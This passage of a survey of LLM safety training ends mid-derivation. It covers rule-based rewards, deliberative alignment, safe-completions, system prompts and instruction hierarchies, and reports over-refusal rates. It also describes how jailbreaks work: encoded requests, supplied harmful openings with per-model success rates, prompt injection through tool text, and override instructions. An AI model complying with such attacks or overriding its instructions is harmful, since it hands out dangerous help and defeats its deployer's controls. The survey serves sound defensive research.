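The main argument for a constitution is that people can read it. Nobody can work out the aims of a model's training by reading tens of thousands of comparisons, even if the developer publishes them. A developer can also change a principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone. But "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that automated feedback may obscure how decisions come about and lead developers to release models that people have hardly observed. The researchers chose the paper's principles fairly casually and thought that a wider group should write future ones.

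Anthropic still uses a constitution, including for Claude Fable 5.1. A constitution describes the behaviour the developer wants, but only tests can show how closely the model follows it.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much discretion. OpenAI wanted to specify which requests its models should refuse and in what style. The team also found that models judge narrow questions more accurately than broad ones, so it split its policy into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user" and "provides at least part of what the user asked for".

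The policy first assigns each request to a type. The model should comply with some requests, refuse others briefly, and decline more gently in cases such as self-harm. During reinforcement learning, a grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true of the answer, and a weighted sum of these probabilities adjusts the usual reward:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

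$R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Most $\phi_i$ are the probability that one statement is true, and $w_i$ is the weight of each $\phi_i$. To set the weights, the team had a model write good and bad answers whose correct order followed from the policy. The team then chose weights that, as far as possible, scored each better answer at least one point above each worse one. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader has to be a capable model. The largest one judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%.

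If the policy requires the model to answer the cleaning question, a complete answer scores highest and a lecture loses points. If the policy requires a refusal, a short apology scores highest. Neither type of response suits a question that is only partly harmless.

The team compared three models, and researchers who knew the policy well judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

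| Safety training | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Training with rules produced four fifths fewer over-refusals than training on human labels, but allowed some unsafe answers. On a larger set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, Meta's classifier Llama Guard also rated more answers unsafe after training with rules (4.8%) than after training on human labels (1.2%). The rules score higher on OpenAI's headline measure because it gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a developer who worries about weapons might prefer the model that refuses too much.

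The human labels might also have worked better if they had been collected more carefully. The first model that OpenAI trained on them refused every harmless prompt in the test, because the data had too few examples of needless refusals that annotators had rated low. The 15.3% figure comes from a later attempt with corrected data.

### Deliberative alignment

Both of these methods train a model on scores and examples without showing it the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

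OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For the cleaning question, it would put the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt. The model then reasons about how the policy applies and writes an answer. OpenAI removes the policy from each example, uses a model given the policy to help filter out poor examples, and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. This teaches the model to recall and apply the policy when the prompt contains only the question. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the answers. The process doesn't require people to label answers or chains of thought.

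In an example from OpenAI, a user used a simple cipher to disguise a request for help evading the police. The o1 model decoded the request in its chain of thought, noted that the user was trying to trick it, found the rule that applied and refused. For the cleaning question, a model could similarly reason that its policy allows safety advice but not instructions for causing harm.

OpenAI reports that o1 gave fewer harmful answers than its earlier model GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. The two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much this method contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the test used jailbreaks designed for models without this training, and he expects new ones that target the chain of thought.

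Mowshowitz considers the method good at making models refuse what the policy forbids. His main objection is that reasoning about a rulebook helps a model that already tries to do what its developer wants, but a more capable model with other aims could use the same skill to pursue them. He also worries that using a model to judge answers during training could reinforce any mistakes it starts with.

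A wider comparison supports the idea that reasoning can help. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, attacked 32 open-weight models in many ways, and the three that held up best were all reasoning models. However, the smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model's reasoning were less safe than the models they were built from, so learning to reason doesn't by itself make a model safer. Li and colleagues also suggest that differences between model families partly reflect how much each developer invested in safety.

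### Safe-completions

OpenAI's reasoning models still had to either comply with a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks. Both were requests for the same information, but one was worded slightly more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3 refused that one and answered the other in full.

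For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore based the reward on the answer's content instead of the user's apparent intent. The fine-tuning examples cover three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without usable details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety, $s$, and another scores helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is their product:

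$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. Answers to the cleaning question might be scored as follows, using made-up numbers.

| Answer | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the products and gives amounts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Names the products and explains what to do after an accident | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
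| The same, with a vague hint about amounts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The third answer is the one OpenAI wants. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. The last row shows a limit of the formula, which is that a slight violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer more helpful. The reward therefore depends heavily on how strictly the safety model scores small violations.

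OpenAI also changed its policy on crime. Under the old version, a model refused if a prompt resembled a request for instructions. Under the new version, an answer breaks the rules if it would make a harmful act materially easier. If the user says outright that they want to poison someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two otherwise similar models, one trained with refusals and one with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers judged the answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour by their own standards, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The share of unsafe answers was 13% for the refusal-trained model and 10% for the safe-completion model, compared with 15% for o3 and 10% for GPT-5. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful than the refusal-trained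 one in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

The study measured helpfulness on a four-point scale, where a flat refusal scores 1, instead of counting over-refusals. Among safe answers, the controlled model's average rose slightly for harmless prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones, where explanations and alternatives replaced flat refusals. The remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. However, the controlled model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about crime, although Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly minor.

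*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in post-training from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Its method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Changing the objective

Two other methods keep the human comparisons but use them differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. In RLHF, the best possible model satisfies $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the $\log Z$ terms cancel, so the language model's own probabilities can take the place of the reward scores in the Bradley-Terry loss:

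$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but the model still learns the raters' mistakes. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead gives each answer a harm score $c$ and maximizes the reward $r$ while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit $d$. Training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$ and raises the weight $\lambda$ while the average harm score is above $d$, so the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed balance between helpfulness and safety. Because the limit applies to an average, many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

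### Newer training for reasoning models

A reasoning model can reveal dangerous details in its chain of thought and then refuse in its answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the model for four things, each scored by a grader model: assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, keeping both the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, making the two consistent, and giving useful advice when it refuses. Scoring the reasoning also risks teaching the model to leave things out of it.

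A second set of rewards encourages the model to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The table shows the results for a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

| Training | Hostile prompts handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.7% | 4.7% |
| Safety rewards only | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| Safety rewards and rewards for answering | 96.1% | 22.3% |

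The second set of rewards more than halved over-refusal but lowered the safety score by about three points. The model still refused harmless test prompts designed to provoke refusals almost five times as often as before.

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics or programming. To limit this, Sun and colleagues compare two directions at each training step: $g_s$, which improves safety, and $g_r$, which improves general reasoning. If they conflict, the method removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning:

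$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If the inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is positive or zero, the update stays the same. The model's average score on tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, tried to make models more alert by training them on questions that mostly have nothing to do with safety. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that misses the trap recommends walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. The researchers took 72,000 examples from a Chinese forum known for trick questions. A frozen copy of the model received a note explaining each trap, and the model in training learned to match the copy's word choices without seeing the note. The model then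 went through ordinary safety training.

Across three models and three sets of attacks, this preparation lowered the attack success rate by an average of 12 percentage points compared with safety training alone. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by 0.8 to 2 points. The prepared models were hardly better at working out the aim of a disguised request, but they more often stopped before planning a harmful answer. When the researchers combined the trick questions with a stronger safety method, the benefit shrank to 2.35 points. They trained each version only once. Nearly 1% of the trick questions concerned safety, so a small part of the effect might come from those.

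### The same weights still produce the answer

All of these methods use graders and reward models only during training. When someone later asks the cleaning question, a single model has to recognize the danger, recall what it learned about the policy and write the answer. The developer could add a guardrail by having a grader check the finished answer or by training a separate classifier from a constitution.

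Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found traces of the original model's behaviour after safety training. They taught small open-weight models to reason about safety policies by imitating stronger models, then had the small models answer each harmful prompt eight times. For many prompts that a model had failed in a single attempt, more than half of its eight answers were safe. The unsafe answers often contained safety reasoning too, but the computations behind them were closer to those of the model before this training.

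The researchers used this similarity to pick whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model's. Attack success fell by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, while scores fell by about 8% on mathematics and about 11% on general knowledge. Reinforcement learning after the imitation stage didn't remove the problem. If these findings carry over to larger models, a model might withhold the amounts from one person who asks the cleaning question and give them to another who asks it in the same words.

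## Steering a model through its prompt: in-context training

If the supermarket's assistant answers the dangerous half of the cleaning question, the supermarket can rewrite the system prompt. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) lists "in-context training" beside RLHF as a way to make models safer, but doesn't define it. The term can cover three practices. A deployer can put instructions in the system prompt or add worked examples of good answers. Both work on a closed-source model and take effect from the next request. The third, context distillation, trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. This changes the weights, so only the developer can do it.

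### Fourteen invented conversations

A pretrained model given text that shows a polite and careful assistant will most likely continue the text in the same manner. Anthropic tested this before its work with RLHF. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, and the assistant in it never refuses anything.

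The team placed this prompt in front of requests to models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights. On about 200 pairs of answers written by the researchers, the models picked the better answer more often with the prompt than without it. They also improved on the pairs about harmlessness, so they had picked up more from the conversations than the behaviour those conversations showed directly. The team also had the models continue 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and for toxic openings the reduction was greater in larger models. It made small models worse at programming but the two largest slightly better.

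Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompts to be enough. A model that imitates an honest assistant may sound like one and still mislead users, for example by implying that it can book a flight when it can't.

### Can examples replace training?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a few examples in the prompt can achieve much of what fine-tuning and RLHF do. They checked how the pretrained version of Llama 2 ranked each token, or piece of text, in the tuned version's answers. The token was the pretrained model's top choice in 77.7% of cases and among its top three in 92.2%. The rest mostly reflected style and caution, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". These few tokens can matter a great deal, since one early word may decide whether the answer is a refusal.

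The researchers then wrote a 671-word prompt for pretrained models, with general safety instructions and three questions with sample answers. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better. ChatGPT rated the safety of the models' responses to 200 hostile requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

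| Average safety score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with a bare template | 1.57 | 1.50 | – |
| Pretrained, with three examples | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Pretrained, with eight examples | 4.97 | – | 5.00 |
| Tuned by the developer | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

The content of the prompt mattered more than the presence of examples. Plain questions and answers, without the safety instructions or the careful style, raised the smaller Llama 2's score only to 1.97. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) had proposed searching a collection of about 9,700 example questions for the ones most relevant to each request. Lin and colleagues' own version of this method scored 2.17.

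With three examples in its prompt, the larger Llama 2 was also rated more helpful than its tuned version, which refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. Going from three examples to eight made the smaller Llama 2 safer but less helpful. The hostile requests came from existing collections, so nobody had written them to defeat this prompt.

In a reply, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, a standard test that asks a question and then a follow-up and scores the answers out of 10. The larger Llama 2 again came close to its tuned version (7.11 against 7.20), but the gap was wider for most other models. The pretrained GPT-4 scored 6.50 with the prompt, against 8.99 for the tuned version, and most of the difference came from the follow-up questions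 (5.04 against 9.03).

The examples in the prompt showed only single questions, which may explain the poor follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30. Removing the written rules made hardly any difference in the model they checked. MT-Bench doesn't measure safety, but weak follow-ups are a bad sign for safety because *Llama 2* reports that models gave unsafe answers more often in longer conversations than in response to single questions.

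This debate is about pretrained models, which few deployers can use. Zhao and colleagues needed a special research programme to access the pretrained GPT-4. A supermarket that pays for a hosted model gets one that has already been through RLHF, so the examples it puts in the prompt add to that training rather than replace it.

### Turning a prompt into weights

A long prompt costs computation on every request and takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once. Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation to avoid both problems. It minimizes this loss:

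$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

$C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $X$ is text from a large collection, such as the pretraining data. $p_0$ processes $X$ with the prompt in front and produces probabilities for what comes next. $p_\theta$ processes $X$ without the prompt, and training moves its probabilities towards those of $p_0$.

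Suppose that, with the prompt, the original model starts its answer to a scam request with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time. Without the prompt, the figures are 10% and 90%. The divergence at this point is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.9)$, or about 1.36. It reaches zero when the new model starts with "Sorry" 80% of the time without the prompt.

Distillation preserves the effect that a prompt has on the model's predictions. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text has a different effect, which Askell and colleagues illustrate with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but does not learn from it to begin with 64.

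The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, including toxicity. Contractors who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence that distillation works slightly less well than prompting.

Meta used a simpler version to make Llama 2 safer. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts, collected the model's answers, and then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the instruction removed. Some instructions were more specific, such as one for a request to argue that the moon landing was faked. It identified the request as misinformation and told the model to refute the claim, provide evidence and point to other sources. The specific instructions raised the safety scores more than the general ones.

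The method also made the model refuse harmless prompts more often, so Meta applied it only to hostile ones. Even on those, it could make a good answer vague, because the model addressed the instruction instead of the question. So Meta kept a new answer only if its safety reward model scored it above the old one.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that even after distillation, Meta used a safety prompt in all its evaluations of the finished model and later released the prompt as the default. This prompt caused much of Llama 2's over-refusal on XSTest.

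### Reminding ChatGPT to be responsible

A deployer can also place text before and after the user's message. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) began each prompt with a sentence telling ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful content, and repeated the reminder after the user's message. They tested this on 580 cases, each combining one of 58 published jailbreak prompts with one of 10 harmful requests.

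| Attack success rate | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.7% | 69.6% |

ChatGPT's first figure is high partly because the researchers kept only jailbreaks that had worked against it more than 20% of the time. Vicuna, whose developers had not emphasized safety when they tuned it, improved least, and Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder helps only if the model already has values to be reminded of. Lin and colleagues did get high safety scores from models without any safety training, but they didn't combine their hostile requests with jailbreak prompts.

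A reminder on only one side of the message protected ChatGPT less well than reminders on both sides. Two new attacks that told the model to ignore the surrounding instructions mostly failed. A multi-step attack designed to extract private email addresses was much more successful. The reminder reduced the share of attempts in which ChatGPT gave an address only from around 90% to about 80%.

The reminder hardly affected ChatGPT's results on translation, summarization and most other standard tasks, although accuracy on one logical inference test fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. These tasks contain few requests that look dangerous, so they can't show whether the reminder caused over-refusal. The reminder also made ChatGPT talk more about its own responsibility.

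### The user writes in the same place

An attacker can use the same methods that make a prompt useful for safety. The model computes the probability of an answer $y$ from the system prompt $s$ and the user's messages $u$ together, as $\pi(y\mid s,u)$. Markers in the text separate the two, but the model has to learn from training what the markers mean. The user can therefore put instructions and examples in $u$ that make a refusal less likely, counteracting those in $s$ that make it more likely. The user also writes last and can try again. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) includes 504 tests of whether examples of unrelated tasks draw a model away from its system prompt.

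Other people's text can enter the prompt too, including any instructions in a web page or email that an assistant reads. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a model in this situation to a computer that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full access to the system.

OpenAI's solution was to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The system prompt comes first, then the user, then text from tools such as a web search. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's assistant should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell the customer a car for one dollar.

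The training data covered both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, a model wrote requests, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request together. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't continue. They produced some of these answers through context distillation. They gave the model a text with an added warning not to follow any instructions inside it, used GPT-4 to remove the answers that failed, and trained the model on the rest without the warning.

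The researchers applied this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy data. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including jailbreaks. The trained model did worse on two sets of harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks, one of which consisted of innocent questions about the system prompt. Writing the ranking into the system prompt, without the training, gave much less protection. Wallace and colleagues expected strong attacks to still succeed.

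### How well system prompts hold

A year later, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Control Illusion* that models often failed to follow the ranking. They gave six models 1,200 tasks with conflicting instructions about form. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they followed the system prompt only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average. GPT-4o followed it 40.8% of the time, less often than its smaller version did. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system prompt's rule raised its result on the simpler tasks from 47% to 64%. Many deployers would gladly let a user choose the length of an answer, so these failures are less serious than a failure to keep a safety rule.

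In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested rules a business might care about more, such as forbidden topics, confidential data and limits on tool use. On average, the 32 model configurations followed the system prompt over the user 84.6% of the time. GPT 5.4 did so 98.3% of the time, and Qwen 3, an open-weight model, 60.4%. The tests differ from those in Geng and colleagues' study, so the higher figures don't measure progress since then.

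Compliance depended heavily on the kind of rule. Models kept to restrictions on topic and opinion 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. Wording also mattered. On a set of direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the rules rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it, an instruction the supermarket could add in a minute.

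The models were less reliable at ignoring instructions from tools. When a web page, email or file contained an instruction that the user hadn't authorized, the models ignored it 69.6% of the time on average. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions in 92.7% of cases but ignored instructions from tools in only 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored the instructions from tools in every case.

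Models do much worse when they have to rank instructions from many sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported over 99% accuracy for GPT-5 on tests with two levels of priority. On the paper's own many-level test, GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%. The researchers estimate that at least 80% is achievable. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five levels and penalizes more serious violations more heavily.

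System prompts can also correct some faults from training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes unwanted habits that models pick up from their training data. When the researchers ran Claude models with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes, these habits appeared much less often but didn't disappear. But *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, cites studies in which models became less consistent as the number of guidelines grew, when the guidelines changed order, and over long conversations.

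## Why safety training gives way under hostile prompts

Safety training works well against people who simply ask for something harmful. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, sent GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 32 harmful requests based on the two companies' red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with 3% of them and Claude with none. When the researchers tried 28 jailbreaks on every request, at least one worked for each request on each model, although they counted any answer on the topic as a success, however poor.

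Both models are long out of date, but newer ones are just as resistant to plain harmful requests. In January 2026, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each complied with fewer than 2% of a standard set of harmful requests. Training therefore prevents harmful answers in nearly all ordinary conversations, including those with a malicious user who makes no special effort to get around it. It fails when someone makes that effort or trains the model further.

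### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can make the first two conflict with the third. When the pupil asks a homework tutor for a scene in a play, the tutor follows the instruction about form, as it has learned to do. Once the scene is under way, a full solution is a more natural continuation than a refusal.

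To test this explanation, the researchers wrote style instructions that made it hard to refuse. GPT-4 then complied with 25% of the harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the instructions, it complied with none, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

The paper traces the conflict to the training objective, including the KL penalty and the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in for InstructGPT. The penalty can't be the main reason in every model, because it was almost negligible in Anthropic's early training. Training for helpfulness probably matters more, because it rewards the model for doing what users ask.

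### Abilities that safety training doesn't cover

The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues disguised harmful requests with a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them and complied with 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding and complied with 34%, so the more capable model was more vulnerable to this attack. The paper concludes that larger models and more data won't solve the problem unless safety training also covers the new abilities.

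Training against known attacks helps only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the study, but other kinds of jailbreak still worked. It also refused a harmless question presented as role-play. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for the same explanation from attacks that combine several techniques the model resists individually.

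A model's abilities can also help it refuse, as when OpenAI's o1 decoded a disguised request and declined it. But this doesn't happen reliably. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking was one of the three safest models in Li and colleagues' comparison, yet attacks on it succeeded 4.4 times as often when the requests were encoded.

### Safety in the first few words

Wei and colleagues tested models from the outside. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at how safety training had changed the probabilities of individual tokens. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared a safety-trained model with its pretrained version at every position $k$ in the answer:

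$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. In Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the model without safety training would. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

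The opening has this much influence because models learn in pretraining that a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. The pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers start with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely. Lin and colleagues had found something similar by comparing how pretrained and tuned models rank tokens.

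Suppose a trained model starts writing a requested scam email once in a thousand attempts, and finishes 90% of the emails it starts. It writes a complete email in only 0.09% of attempts, which looks very safe. But an attacker who can get it past the opening will get a complete email 90% of the time.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. Annotators don't write demonstrations that start with half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once nearly all of its answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what it would have written after a harmful opening.

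Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why safety training mostly changes the opening of a refusal. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty produces almost no training signal, and after the first words of a refusal, the pretrained model can predict much of the rest. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but in the two Llama models they measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening to only around 0.5, so later tokens should still produce some training signal.

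### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to train on the missing examples. They paired 256 harmful requests with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and fine-tuned Llama 2 to produce the refusal even after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r\mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

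In half of the examples, $k$ was zero, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$, so that the model keeps answering them as before. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

| Attack success rate on Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
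| Computer-optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with unusual settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The remedy worked best against the attack that most resembled its training examples, but it only halved the success rate of attacks that used optimized text.

The result also holds for a newer model. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with the same method and settings. Attacks that supply the first ten tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 0.6% of the time, down from 81.5%.

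Lyu and colleagues doubt that greater depth is enough. They found that a short harmful passage can redirect an answer even after a long stretch of refusal, because the model tends to continue whatever came last. They therefore propose adversarial training. Each step searches for the partial answer from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, then trains the model to return to a refusal from there. A simple version, which searches only among randomly placed passages, made models more robust to this attack and remained competitive against several common attacks.

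Other researchers have changed the order or the form of the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO, raising the average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. Sun and colleagues reward a model for reasoning about safety. They report that it diverges greatly from the original model throughout its answers to harmful requests, but only slightly on general tasks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change near the start of the answer but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request, which determines the rest of the answer.

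A large divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, not that it made them safe, so attack tests remain the better evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that studies of selected models are compatible with shallow alignment but don't establish that post-training affects only style. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives reason for optimism about deeper training. It reports that when the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn was inserted partway through a harmful answer, the model's internal state at that point clearly indicated the harm, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone.

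### How current services respond to a supplied opening

Some hosted services let a deployer write the beginning of the model's answer, for example to set its format. Li and colleagues used such features, or the nearest equivalent, to start answers in ways that led the model towards compliance.

| Attack success rate | Plain request | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
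| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |

Developers have since replaced several of these models. The weakness isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted even though its service officially let users write the start of the model's answer. But the results don't isolate the effect of training, because Grok's service returned errors from a separate safety mechanism, and a service without the feature may not have treated the supplied text as the start of the answer.

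Reasoning before answering also helped. With full reasoning, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B complied with none of the requests in one test set, even when the researchers supplied a strongly worded opening. With reduced reasoning, it complied with 35.2%. Reasoning gives a model time to reconsider a bad start, but it helps less without an attack. Across four other models, reasoning raised the share of unsafe responses to one set of plain requests from 9.3% to 16.3%. Much of the increase came from harmful material in the reasoning, and the share was 10.8% when counting only the final answers.

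### A theorem about long prompts

These remedies make harmful answers rarer, but that may not be enough. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that still has some probability after training.

The proof treats the model's probabilities as a mixture of two components:

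$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone has written a prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- $P_-$ goes on behaving badly whatever text comes before.
- Each further sentence written in the manner of $P_-$ is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by a factor whose logarithm averages more than some $\beta > 0$.

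The prompt then acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, a prompt $s$ changes the odds of the bad component to

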